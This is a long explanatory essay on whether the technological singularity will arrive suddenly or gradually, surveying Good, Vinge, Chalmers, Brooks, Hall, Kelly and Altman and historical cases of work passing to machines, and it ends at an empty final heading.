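# Gradual versus sudden technological singularity: will machines take over human tasks one by one?

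## What "singularity", "gradual" and "sudden" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical change that machines with at least human-level intelligence would bring to human affairs. It would be so large that earlier ways of predicting the future would fail. Writers disagree about whether and when it will happen, whether it is desirable, and whether it would be sudden or gradual. Many picture a moment when a machine smarter than any person comes into existence, after which everything changes quickly. Others expect machines to take over human tasks one at a time, over decades, so that nobody could later name the day the singularity happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks calls it a period, not an event. Some of this disagreement is about what machines will do, but a surprising amount comes from people using the same words for different things.

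### Good's machine and Vinge's singularity

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which machines improve the design of machines, each round faster or larger than the last. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has proved more accurate than his date.

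Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, so a program that outplays every grandmaster and out-argues every tax lawyer but cannot run a meeting is not an ultraintelligent machine. If machines take over intellectual work one task at a time, they meet the definition only when they take over the last task. But a machine that was better than any engineer at designing machines could start the feedback loop even while people still did most other things better. Good's passage therefore contains two thresholds, which machines could reach years apart.

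Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He named four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

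Vinge knew that the word had an older use. In a 1958 tribute, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant a great deal of ordinary progress, whereas he himself wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without superhumanity, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

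Vinge expected machines to take over human work step by step. He wrote that automation would replace higher and higher level jobs, and that truly productive work would belong to a steadily smaller and more elite part of humanity. But he considered this a symptom of an approaching singularity rather than the singularity itself. A gradualist who uses "singularity" for the sum of all those replacements is using the word much as von Neumann did, for a transformation of human life that accumulates. Vinge could accept the gradualist's whole account up to some date in the 2030s and still say that the singularity had not yet begun. They would disagree only about the word unless they also made different predictions about what happens next.

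In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. Most of the discussion concerns accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, or an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. A less common meaning places the singularity at the midpoint of an S-shaped growth curve, where progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down, which is almost the opposite of the popular image. Sandberg also found confusion over whether a point in time or the process as a whole matters, which is nearly the same as the dispute between the sudden and gradual camps.

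The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it means any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strictest sense, it means that speed and intelligence become infinite. The laws of physics as we know them rule this out, and Sandberg says few if any people find it plausible. Chalmers placed the core sense between these two and identified it with Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite. Gradualists mostly use the loose sense and their opponents the core sense. The definition at the top of this section fits both, since it requires machines at or beyond human intelligence and a breakdown in our ability to predict, but leaves open how long that breakdown takes.

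### Tasks, jobs and handovers

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can complete, such as drafting a letter, reading a scan or unloading a van. A job is a bundle of tasks. A hotel receptionist checks guests in, answers the telephone, calms people whose rooms are not ready, watches the door at night and reports broken lifts. If a machine takes over check-in, the receptionist has four tasks left and some spare time. The hotel may then ask her to do more of those four, give her something new or employ fewer receptionists. The job disappears only when too little work is left to justify paying somebody to do it. Claims about tasks therefore do not translate directly into claims about jobs, because machines can take over many tasks while the list of job titles hardly changes.

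What a machine can do is different from what people let it do. A handover happens when a task passes from people to machines in actual use. For example, computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but people have not handed tournament chess over to them, because spectators want to see people play.

The pace of change can be measured in three ways. *Ability* is what machines can do. *Use* is what people have them do. *Output* is how much more the economy, or science, produces as a result. Any one of these can change quickly while the other two change slowly.

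For example, suppose a clerk at a wholesaler compares each delivery note with the matching invoice and flags the differences. In 2029 the best machine misses one difference in five, which makes it useless, and in 2030 a new machine misses almost none. Measured by what machines can do, the change takes one year.

The firms take longer to adopt the machine. Some still receive paper notes, some have years left on contracts for older software, and some want a person to blame when a shipment goes astray. If half of them use the machine by 2040, the same change, measured by use, is only half finished after ten years.

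The effect on output comes later still. In the first years, the clerk whose machine does the checking has a quieter afternoon, and the wholesaler ships as many boxes as before. The gain appears when managers rearrange the work, say in 2045, so that the clerk does something else of value or the warehouse runs on fewer paid hours. Even then, it would be too small to show up in any national statistic. If the checking filled a tenth of a clerk's week, if one worker in a hundred is such a clerk, and if half the firms have made the switch, the machine has freed 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005 of all working hours, or one hour in two thousand.

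Someone following the laboratory tests would accurately report that the machine had arrived overnight, while an economist looking at the national accounts would, just as accurately, report no change.

A machine's ability can also improve slowly while its use spreads quickly. Suppose the machine's accuracy had risen by one percentage point a year for twenty years, and the insurers agreed to cover its mistakes when it reached 98%. Most wholesalers might then switch to it within eighteen months.

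The total across all tasks can also change at a different pace from any single task, so a sudden change in one trade is little guide to the whole. If machines take over each task overnight, but the dates are scattered over fifty years, the total rises gradually. If one general machine becomes able to do ten thousand tasks in the same year, the total jumps, at least when measured by what machines are able to do.

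### How sudden is "sudden"?

"Sudden" means very little until the speaker specifies the measure and the number of years. Writers on the singularity have been loose about the timescale. The 1993 essay by Vinge, the writer most closely associated with the singularity as an event, describes a change that might come in the blink of an eye. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* set out two cases. In a "hard takeoff", the whole transition takes a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and arrives without obvious precursors. In a "soft takeoff", it takes years, and people may argue even about when it began and ended. Vinge thought a hard takeoff was plausible, perhaps likely, but he dreaded it and hoped for a soft one.

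Chalmers allows even more time. His argument has three levels: AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He claims that AI+ will follow "soon after" AI, and AI++ "soon after" AI+, barring disasters or a decision to stop. For the purposes of the argument, he takes "soon after" to mean within decades, though he adds that "within years" would not be unreasonable. On the most cautious reading, his intelligence explosion could last as long as a working life. Twenty years is about 1,750 times as long as a hundred hours, and people have used the word "singularity" for changes at both ends of that range.

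*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, raises the possibility that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. This is a proper way to make such a claim because it specifies a measure, technological output, and a time span, so even readers who disagree with the forecast can tell what would count against it.

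Speed is also different from a break in the trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the web forum GreaterWrong, distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. People often confuse the two. A discontinuity is a value that the earlier trend gave no reason to expect. A quantity that doubles every month grows very fast, but its growth is continuous in this sense because each month's value can be predicted from the earlier ones.

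*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures such a break in years of past progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's.) If a field improves in one step by as much as it would have improved in ten years at the old rate, that is a ten-year discontinuity. The group's example is a 2007 jump in the ratings of chess programs, equal to a bit over five years of progress. AI Impacts admits that the method relies on judgement, because somebody must decide how to extend the old trend. Measuring ability alone also has limits. Programs had already beaten the human world champion ten years earlier, so the 2007 jump didn't let them take over anything that people still did better.

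A change can also seem sudden without accelerating. Sandberg built a small model of this from a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts far below it and grows linearly as *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time, *a* the starting level and *b* the amount gained each year. But people are bad at telling one less-than-human intelligence from another, and much more alert to differences near their own level. Sandberg therefore makes the machine's *apparent* intelligence grow exponentially, as e^(*a* + *bt*). If *b* is 1, the machine gains one unit every year, while its apparent intelligence multiplies by about 2.7. Observers notice almost nothing for a long time, and then the machine seems to rise rapidly through the human range and beyond it.

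The model shows that surprise is poor evidence of a jump. When people say that some ability "came out of nowhere", it may have appeared suddenly, or they may not have been watching closely. The model is not evidence about real machines, and the exponential is an assumption about human perception that Sandberg chose for simplicity.

### Arrival and aftermath

Even with a measure and a number of years specified, "sudden" can refer to two different periods. The researcher Ben Garfinkel distinguished them in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). "Sudden emergence" is the hypothesis that general machine intelligence will arrive abruptly. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence*, an online reference entry, describes AI development running through a series of mostly inconsequential systems and then leaping to an extremely capable one. "Explosive aftermath" is the hypothesis that, once the first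 highly capable system exists, AI will improve extremely rapidly until it reaches superintelligence. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* notes that people who say "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which of the two they mean.

A sudden emergence of general intelligence and an explosion in progress can each happen without the other. Suppose a laboratory stumbles on a method that turns a mediocre system into a general one over a weekend, but every later improvement is as slow and expensive as improvements in jet engines are today. General intelligence would have emerged suddenly, but no explosion would follow. Now suppose machines take forty years to absorb human tasks, with no surprises on the way, and the last tasks they take over are the ones by which people improve machines. Progress might then accelerate dramatically, even though general intelligence had arrived too gradually for historians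 to date.

This second case is awkward for both gradualists and advocates of the intelligence explosion. Decades of smooth handovers would show that the arrival was gradual, but would show little about the aftermath. An argument about what happens after machines can do research may be sound without giving any reason to expect the years before that to look dramatic.

These distinctions help separate three positions. Gradualists hold that machines will take over human tasks one at a time, and that people will come to see each task, once it is automated, as machine work or as work no human should have to do, so no moment will stand out. Those who expect a sudden change hold that machines able to improve machines will bring about most of the transformation within a few years or less, first in what machines can do and soon after in the rest of the world. A third group expects a long, gradual handover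 that ends in a steep acceleration when machines take over the last of the work that had been limiting the pace.

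## The case that machines take over one task at a time

Most of the gradualist argument is spread across a conference talk, a blog post, a magazine essay and a short manifesto by the head of an AI company. Gradualists have no founding paper comparable to Good's or Vinge's.

### A world that has already changed

Rodney Brooks, then a professor of robotics at MIT and a co-founder of iRobot, gave his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event" in San Francisco on 8 September 2007. It was the keynote of that year's Singularity Summit (Jonas Lamis, 2007, *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*). According to the blogger goatchurch (2007), in *The Panasonic Professor*, Brooks began with his hosts' definition of the singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He did not doubt that it would come, telling the audience, "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'."

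Brooks objected to the way people picture the world around such a machine. He said Hollywood takes the world exactly as it is and adds one thing. *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) recounts his example of the crowd that watched the first hot-air balloon drift over Paris in 1783, who had no grounds for speculating about aircraft noise or air traffic. A Parisian who tried to imagine an airliner would have pictured it above a city of horses and candles, but the city had changed greatly by the time airliners flew over it.

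Brooks expected the same of AI. By the time any general machine intelligence appeared, people would have lived for years with robots that looked after the elderly, and some would have brain implants developed from existing cochlear implants. "We and our world won't be us anymore," he said. In a press report copied in *I think I saw this movie* (2007), he also said that "who is us and who is them" would become a different sort of question. Goatchurch added that we might not notice the turning point if there is no clear "us" and "them" when it comes.

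Brooks also thought a powerful AI was very unlikely to emerge by accident, about as unlikely as somebody accidentally building a 747 in the back yard. If he is right, people will have to build it on purpose, and they will probably build and sell many lesser machines on the way. Brooks later built one such machine, Baxter, a factory robot that an untrained worker could teach by guiding its arms. It cost $22,000, while a conventional industrial robot cost about $500,000 over its lifetime. When the writer Kevin Kelly asked him which jobs at a McDonald's such robots could take, Brooks demurred and suggested it might be thirty years before robots cooked for us (Kelly, 2012, *Better Than Human*).

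The balloon example is a good argument against imagining today's world with one machine added, but a weaker one against a sudden arrival. The world changed greatly between 1900 and 1945, and the atomic bomb still shocked nearly everyone. Brooks's conclusion holds only if the earlier machines that change the world are similar enough to the last one that people are already used to its kind.

### Decisions pass from the bottom up

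Two years after Brooks's talk, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, published *ESP*, a blog post that applied the same idea to power. The post is unsigned and undated, but J. Storrs Hall almost certainly wrote it. Hall became the institute's president in February 2009, and its newsletter of 28 May 2009 credits the blog's posts to him and Christine Peterson. The writer also says he could as easily be tinkering with a flying car as working on AI, which fits Hall, who had written a book on the future of AI. The post probably dates from the middle of 2009, since it appears a few entries above one from late May in the institute's list of posts.

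Hall was replying to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who had argued in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that the story of the singularity was wrong. Nordmann thought technological progress was slowing. His grandmother had seen the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, while he, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers. Hall granted most of this, but thought computers were the part that mattered. He argued that campaigners and scare stories had slowed the technologies people could see and object to, so talent had moved into software, where hardly anybody was objecting.

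He then pointed out that large organizations already run on programs. A government or a company is a set of instructions for people to follow. The American income-tax form would mean nearly the same thing if it were written in COBOL, an old business programming language, and the taxpayer who fills it in acts as the processor. Machines can replace the people in such a system one at a time. A bank, for example, has a procedure for paying out cash: checking the customer's identity and balance, counting the notes and recording the withdrawal. Tellers followed this procedure for generations, and a cash machine follows much the same one, with the same result for the customer.

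Hall argued that because machines replace bank tellers first and bank presidents last, the process is less obvious and less dramatic than it would be in the reverse order. If a bank had appointed a computer as its president in 1985 and kept all its tellers, it would have made front-page news. Instead, machines would take over decisions one at a time, as they became able to make each one as well as people do, or in some cases just "well enough". At first, life would be much the same, and the system would work a little better.

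Hall suspected that the process might never quite finish. Humans would probably remain at the top as figureheads, many of them sincerely believing that they controlled their machines. The post's title comes from this idea and stands for "Eloi Save the Planet", after the idle and comfortable descendants of humanity in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. In *What Singularity?*, published the day before, Hall had claimed that a growing majority of people already did useless work that felt necessary and important. He offered no measurement of this, and it would be hard to measure.

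The teller is also a convenient example because banks write down what tellers should do, but they have no written procedure for what a bank president should do when a large borrower is in trouble. Machines that learn from examples don't need written rules, so later technology has extended Hall's argument to more kinds of work. But a machine that makes a president's decisions in its own way is a bigger change than one that follows a teller's old procedure.

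If figureheads would still believe they were in charge, asking the people at the top can't show whether they are. It would be better to record how often they overrule the machine and what happens when they do. Even that record can mislead, because a pilot who overrules the autopilot only once in ten years may save everyone on board that day, and so is not a figurehead. Kelly, by contrast, thought it irrational to keep human pilots in an airliner to "babysit" an autopilot that could fly it unaided.

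### New jobs, and then machines for those jobs

One objection to the gradual view is that if machines keep taking tasks, people should eventually run out of them, and that would surely be noticeable. Kelly's December 2012 essay in *Wired* contains the gradualists' usual reply. He sorted jobs by whether they already exist or are new, and by whether they seem at first to be for people or for machines.

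| | Seems at first like work for people | Seems at first like work for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing work** | A: people can do it, but machines do it better (weaving cloth, routine X-ray analysis) | B: people cannot do it, but machines can (making computer chips, searching the whole web) |
| **New work** | D: only people can do it, at first (deciding what people want done) | C: work that nobody knew they wanted done until machines made it possible (driving a cart on Mars) |

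Stories about automation are mostly about machines taking over jobs that people already do. Kelly thought the greatest benefits came from machines doing work that people could never have done, which takes nobody's job. He also thought that only other automation could handle most of the new tasks that automation creates.

Kelly argued that people would find new work in jobs that, at first, only humans can do. Once machines have made food, clothing and shelter cheap, people have time to decide that they would rather be ballerinas, mathematicians or yoga teachers. Other jobs would come from tending the machines. He expected self-driving vehicles to create the "trip optimizer", who adjusts the traffic system to save time and energy, and robot surgery to create work for people who keep the machines sterile. In time these jobs would become routine and robots would take them too, while people moved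 on to newer ones. He described seven stages in a worker's attitude to this process, from disbelief that a machine could do the job to relief that it cannot do the new one.

Kelly concluded that people would always have at least one job, which is to keep making jobs for robots. His premises don't support "always", because he says only that robots cannot decide what people want done "at least for a long while", and that it will be many generations before they can.

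The conclusion also depends on two numbers that Kelly does not estimate. Suppose people invent *n* new kinds of work a year and do each for *L* years before machines take it over. In the long run, there will be *n* × *L* of these kinds of work for people to do at any time. With ten new kinds a year that each last forty years, there are 400, and somebody can spend a whole career in one of them. If each lasts only two years, there are 20, and training for one may take longer than the work lasts. Kelly could be right that people never stop inventing new work, and there could still be very little of it for people to do. Economists have tried to measure how much new work appears, but his essay relies on examples.

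Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gives a different reason to expect people to stay busy. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) argues that people are hard-wired to care about other people and do not care very much about machines. Altman adds that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are playing games to entertain ourselves. He hopes jobs a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and he has no doubt they will feel important to the people doing them. Hall had made nearly the same observation about useless work, but he called it a "scary but fulfilling lie".

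### One smooth curve

Altman's essay of 10 June 2025 describes a gradual singularity, although it opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He says that so far it has been much less weird than it seems it should be, because people get used to things. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he writes. In his examples, people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel, or are amazed that it can make a life-saving diagnosis and then ask when it will develop the cure.

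Altman may be an example. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he was looking beyond superintelligent AI and had begun to think about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade.

Altman also writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve." If a quantity doubles every year, then in any year its value ten years ahead is 1,024 times its present value, and its value ten years earlier was about a thousandth of it. The curve therefore looks the same from 2035 as it does from 2025, flat behind and steep ahead. It has no bend that marks where the rapid growth begins, so people who wait for one will never reach it.

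If progress is exponential, this explains very well how an enormous change could lack a visible starting point. But Altman does not show that it is. He asks readers to compare how the idea of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like. As Sandberg's model showed, how a change felt is poor evidence of the shape of the curve.

Much of the essay also describes changes that don't seem "gentle". Altman expects whole classes of jobs to go away. He describes robots that could run an entire supply chain to build more robots, and calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". If researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, he writes, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. A decade's work in a month is 120 times the old pace. He suggests that the world might go from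 solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonization the next. Most of this resembles what Good described. Altman is a gradualist because he thinks living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

Altman runs a company that would benefit if people believed that. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, in Mowshowitz's view, the default is very clearly that it won't be. The two are partly talking about different things, since a change can be smooth and still go badly. Altman himself lists getting AI systems to act as people really want among the problems still to be solved.

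### The argument in steps

Put together, the gradualist argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tasks differ in how difficult they are for machines.
2. Machines master the easier tasks first.
3. Each handover is small and useful, so people accept it.
4. After each handover, people adjust their idea of what human work is.
5. Therefore no single step looks like a singularity.

The first four are empirical claims that researchers could test. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that debates about whether AGI will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change, rather than objective disagreements about the technology. That seems right about the choice of comparisons, since no experiment will settle whether AI is more like the balloon or the bomb. But researchers can record when machines became able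 to do a task, when people handed it over, and what people thought of the task before and after.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second is true by definition if "easier" means "what machines master first". It is informative only if difficulty can be measured in advance, and forecasters have had trouble finding a way to do that. Hall expected machines to start with the lowest ranks. Kelly expected robots to move from assembly lines to warehouses, fruit picking and cleaning, while software took over the routine parts of office work. In 2025 Altman said that AI agents were already doing "real cognitive work" and that robots able to do tasks in the physical world might follow in 2027.

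The gradualist argument requires the dates when machines take over different tasks to be spread out, but it doesn't require knowing the order. The second premise does not guarantee that spread, because machines might improve fast enough to go from the easiest tasks to the hardest in a year or two. Many people who expect a sudden change believe machines will improve that fast.

The words "small" and "useful" in the third premise apply differently to different people. Kelly says that in the 1990s computerized mortgage appraisals replaced human appraisers "wholesale". That was a minor change in the American economy but a very large one for appraisers. It was useful to banks that saved money, but not to appraisers who lost their income. The premise is safest as a claim about the public as a whole.

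The argument depends more than it appears to on the fourth premise, which is about psychology. Without that premise, people could remember everything that used to be human work, notice that the list was getting long, and at some point conclude that something extraordinary had happened.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if small handovers also have small consequences, a premise gradualists seldom state. Most small handovers do. When a machine takes over checking invoices, for example, checking X-rays does not get faster. But if machines take over the work of improving machines, which employs a tiny share of workers, every later handover may come sooner. Altman's essay describes both the smooth curve and research that could do a decade's work in a month, but it does not explain why the curve would still feel manageable with research moving that fast.

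The conclusion also covers only how each step looks, and many small steps can still add up to a large change. By Kelly's figures, 70 percent of American workers lived on farms two hundred years before he wrote, and automation has since eliminated all but 1 percent of their jobs. That is a loss of about a third of a percentage point a year. No single year would have looked like the end of farming life, but by the end nearly everyone was doing other work.

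The argument also doesn't specify a speed. Suppose all human work consists of a thousand tasks of equal size, and machines take them over one at a time. This would take 83 years at one task a month, and less than three years at one a day. In both cases each step is a thousandth of the whole, and no day stands out from the day before. At the slower pace, though, people have a month to get used to each loss, and most of them will retire before machines take over the last task. At the faster pace, the fourth premise would probably fail first, because people cannot revise their idea of human work every day.

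## How human work comes to be seen as work for machines

The gradualist argument relies on the idea that once machines take over a task, people come to regard it as machine work, or as unfit for people. A long series of takeovers would go unnoticed only if people's views changed this way after nearly every one, and as quickly as machines took over new tasks.

### Kelly's seven stages

Kelly described redefinition in a list he called the Seven Stages of Robot Replacement. The list is older than his *Wired* essay, since Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's 7 Stages of Robot Replacement* had already brought it to readers in September 2011. A worker in Kelly's list thinks, in order:

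1. No machine could do my tasks.
2. It can do many of them, but not all.
3. It can do them all, but it often breaks down and then needs me.
4. It is flawless at the routine work, but I have to train it for anything new.
5. It can have my boring old job, which was plainly never one that "humans were meant to do".
6. My new job is more fun and better paid.
7. I'm so glad no machine can do what I do now.

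Then the worker starts again at the top.

In the first four of Kelly's stages, the worker makes claims about the machine, and most of them turn out to be wrong. At the fifth, he claims instead that the job was never meant for humans, even in the years when he did it and thought nothing else could. Kelly calls the old job boring, not cruel, and his phrase "meant to do" doesn't specify whether people did the job badly, disliked it or should never have had to do it.

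Kelly says the pattern is already emerging, but he cites no survey of workers who have been through it. The sixth stage drew the sharpest objections from Boing Boing's readers. One rewrote it so that the new job pays almost nothing, because robots are so cheap. Another called it fantasy, and a third replied that it had happened several times, for example to people who used to weld and spray-paint cars. Nobody in the exchange knew what the welders went on to earn. Kelly later reprinted the list in his book *The Inevitable*. *The seven stages of denial (that a robot will take your job)* records that the new job in the book's version is "more interesting" instead of "more fun", but still pays more.

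The pay matters because workers who have moved on to something better, like the people Kelly's list describes, can easily say that the old job was beneath them. Those who end up with worse work, or none, will probably remember it as a good job that a machine took away.

It also follows one worker throughout, whereas many redefinitions take longer than a career. Most people who think nobody should have to cut wheat by hand have never tried it. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, an essay for the Computer History Museum, describes this with the conservationists' term "shifting baselines". A young fisherwoman doesn't know how small her catch is compared with past catches, because she has never seen any other kind. The baseline shifts without anyone in this example changing her mind, as people who remember the old state of things die and people who never knew it take their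 place.

An individual can change her mind in months, but a generation takes decades to replace. If redefinition depends mostly on newcomers, it can keep up with the mechanization of farming over two centuries, but not with machines that take over a large share of office work in ten years. Weber similarly says that shifting baselines depend on "generational rates of change", and that trouble comes when machines make masses of people redundant in mid-career.

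People may decide that a job is not for humans because human hands can't do it well enough, because their idea of the job has changed, because they think it wrong to make a person do it, or because the law forbids it. These practical, conceptual, moral and legal shifts happen in different ways, and machines play a different part in each.

### Work that hands cannot do well enough

Kelly's example of practical redefinition is the computer chip, which needs a precision and unwavering attention that human bodies don't have. People have trouble making even one brass screw without a machine, he says, while automated equipment can make a thousand identical ones an hour.

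People once did part of this work by hand. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors. Draughtsmen drew the circuit and cut its enlarged pattern into sheets of red film, and cameras then shrank the pattern to size. A large chip today has tens of billions of transistors. Drawing 50 billion of them at one per second, without sleeping, would take a person nearly 1,600 years.

Besides outperforming people at drawing circuits, machines made possible a product that people could not make. Once customers came to expect that product, drawing circuits by hand was no longer an option, whether or not anyone thought cutting red film was undignified.

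Practical redefinition is therefore the least controversial kind, and probably the quickest, but it requires people to trust the machine as well as need it. Kelly says that we no longer value irregularities when travelling at 70 miles per hour, so the fewer people who touch a car as it is made, the better. He adds that people still tend not to trust machines with more complicated chores, which has made them slow to notice how many such chores machines have already mastered.

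### When "computer" was a job title

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person employed by an observatory, an insurer or an army to do long calculations. In a 1950 paper, the mathematician Alan Turing still wrote "human computer" and "digital computer" to distinguish the two, but today "computer" on its own means the machine.

Weber notes that people had also long considered mathematics and logic pinnacles of the human intellect, until engineers found that simple on/off switches, wired together, could do much of both. In 1955 the AI pioneer John McCarthy described the problem of artificial intelligence as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. By that test, the first electronic computers had already solved part of the problem, though hardly anyone now calls a pocket calculator intelligent.

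Once a machine can solve a problem, people stop counting the solution as intelligence, a pattern researchers call the AI effect. Reading printed letters was a classic AI problem until programs did it reliably, and then it became a utility. Weber quotes Brooks on working in the field: "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". He also quotes another *Wired* piece by Kelly, who wrote that people would once have said only a superintelligent AI could drive a car or beat a human at chess. When machines did these things, people decided the achievements were obviously mechanical.

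Wounded pride is one explanation for the AI effect. A more respectable one is that people were correcting a bad prediction. They thought chess required intelligence, so they expected a machine that played it well to be able to do many other things too. Early researchers wanted that flexibility but got a program that could only play chess, and people who then stopped calling chess a test of intelligence were revising their view to fit the result. This defence weakens as single systems learn to do many tasks, because people are no longer dismissing a narrow program.

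Weber also gives a more mundane reason why some successful AI stopped being called AI. Funding for AI collapsed several times after disappointing results, so researchers who needed money kept "artificial intelligence" out of their grant proposals and renamed their work pattern recognition, machine translation or expert systems.

Chess shows that people can stop admiring a machine's achievement without giving up the task. Jones (2022) recounts in *Labour, Work, and Automation* that world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to it 3½–2½ in 1997. One journalist told readers to "be afraid". Twenty years later, Kasparov did not share this pessimism and argued that a person and a machine play chess best together.

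People came to regard winning at chess as something a mere program can do, but they kept playing. They came to regard arithmetic the same way, but they also stopped seeing it as work for humans, because the employers of human computers, unlike chess spectators, didn't care who did it. The AI effect changes what people call intelligent, but it is poor evidence that they have stopped thinking of a task as theirs.

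### Work that people condemn

Moral and legal redefinitions of work leave better records, because campaigners write pamphlets and parliaments pass acts. The dates of these records help show whether machines led people to condemn the work, or people condemned it first and then looked for a machine to do it.

| Work | Condemnation | Substitute | Effective ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys climbing chimneys in Britain | 1770s | 1803 | 1875 |
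| Children riding racing camels in Qatar and the UAE | 1990s | 2005 | 2005 |
| Clearing human waste by hand in India | Early 1900s | 1970 for latrines, 2018 for a sewer robot | None so far, despite laws of 1993 and 2013 |
| Driving a car | Only in forecasts | 2020, in parts of one American city | None |

British master sweeps sent small boys up flues too narrow for a man. Some boys got stuck and suffocated, and in 1775 the surgeon Percivall Pott linked soot to a cancer common among sweeps. The philanthropist Jonas Hanway campaigned for the boys from the 1770s, and Parliament passed a first, weak act in 1788, when no machine could yet do the work.

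In 1803 campaigners in London founded the Society for Superseding the Necessity of Climbing Boys. They offered a prize for a device that could replace the boys, who climbed chimneys to clean them. The inventor George Smart produced a brush on hollow rods, threaded on a cord so that a sweep could push it up from the hearth. People had condemned the use of climbing boys about thirty years before Smart built his device, and that condemnation was the reason he built it.

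The brush changed the argument, though. Before it, anyone uneasy about using boys could say that dirty chimneys caught fire and there was no other way to clean them. Afterwards, defenders had to say that a brush couldn't get round the bends in old flues, which was true of some flues. The House of Lords rejected a bill in 1819. In 1840 Parliament prohibited anyone under 21 from climbing a chimney, but many sweeps ignored the law. The practice ended only after an 1875 act made sweeps obtain a licence through the police. Boys had kept climbing chimneys for 72 years after a machine existed because they were cheap, altering a crooked flue cost money, and nobody was checking.

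Camel owners in the Gulf wanted the lightest possible riders, and traffickers supplied small boys from countries such as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sudan. Human-rights groups condemned the trade in the 1990s. The UAE announced a ban on riders under 15 in 2002, but small children went on racing. Qatar then turned to a Swiss company, K-Team, for a robot jockey that the owner could control by radio from a car beside the track. Robots began to race in 2005. Qatar and the UAE both barred child riders that year, and these bans largely held.

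The UAE's 2002 ban had failed without the robot, which let owners obey the law and still race their camels. This made it easier for the two governments to give in to foreign pressure. But that pressure also peaked in 2005, when the American government put both countries in the lowest tier of its annual report on human trafficking, so they might have given in even without the robot.

People had condemned the use of children in both chimney sweeping and camel racing. Machines took the children out of danger but did not eliminate human work. A man still pushes the brush up the chimney, and the camel's owner operates the robot's whip.

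Progress has been less steady in India, where people still clear human excrement by hand from dry latrines, open drains and sewers. Nearly everyone who does this work, known as "manual scavenging", is a Dalit, from the castes that others once called untouchable. Gandhi denounced the practice in the early twentieth century. In 1970, the social reformer Bindeshwar Pathak began to promote a cheap flush latrine that needed no scavenger. India banned the employment of manual scavengers in 1993 and passed a stronger law in 2013. In 2018, the Kerala company Genrobotics introduced a robot for cleaning sewers. Yet hundreds of workers have died in sewers and septic tanks since the 2013 law.

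That law is also narrower than its reputation suggests. For sewers and septic tanks, it only prohibits employers from sending people in without protective gear and safety precautions, so the work is still legal with them. Many employers don't provide them, because the labour is cheap and the workers have little power to complain. Caste is a large part of the reason. People who agree that the work is unfit for them or their children can still tolerate other people's children doing it.

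### A ban on human driving?

Machines did not lead people to condemn the work in any of these cases, but they could with driving. Driverless taxis have carried the public in parts of Phoenix, Arizona, since 2020, but so far no country has banned people from driving because machines can do it. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that people might one day outlaw human driving as too dangerous. In 2017 Bob Lutz, a former vice-chairman of General Motors, forecast that legislators would have human-driven vehicles off the highways within 15 to 20 years.

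Climbing chimneys was dangerous for boys whether or not anyone had invented a brush, but human driving counts as bad only in comparison with something that drives better. More than a million people a year die on the world's roads, and the public mostly accepts these deaths as a necessary consequence of getting about. If driverless cars were much safer and could go everywhere, that excuse would fail, as the excuse for using climbing boys did. The machine would come first, then condemnation of human driving, and then perhaps a law against it, which is the order Kelly's fifth stage requires.

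The earlier cases are a warning against expecting the last step soon. Drivers are also far more numerous than master sweeps, and they vote.

### Do people give up what machines can do?

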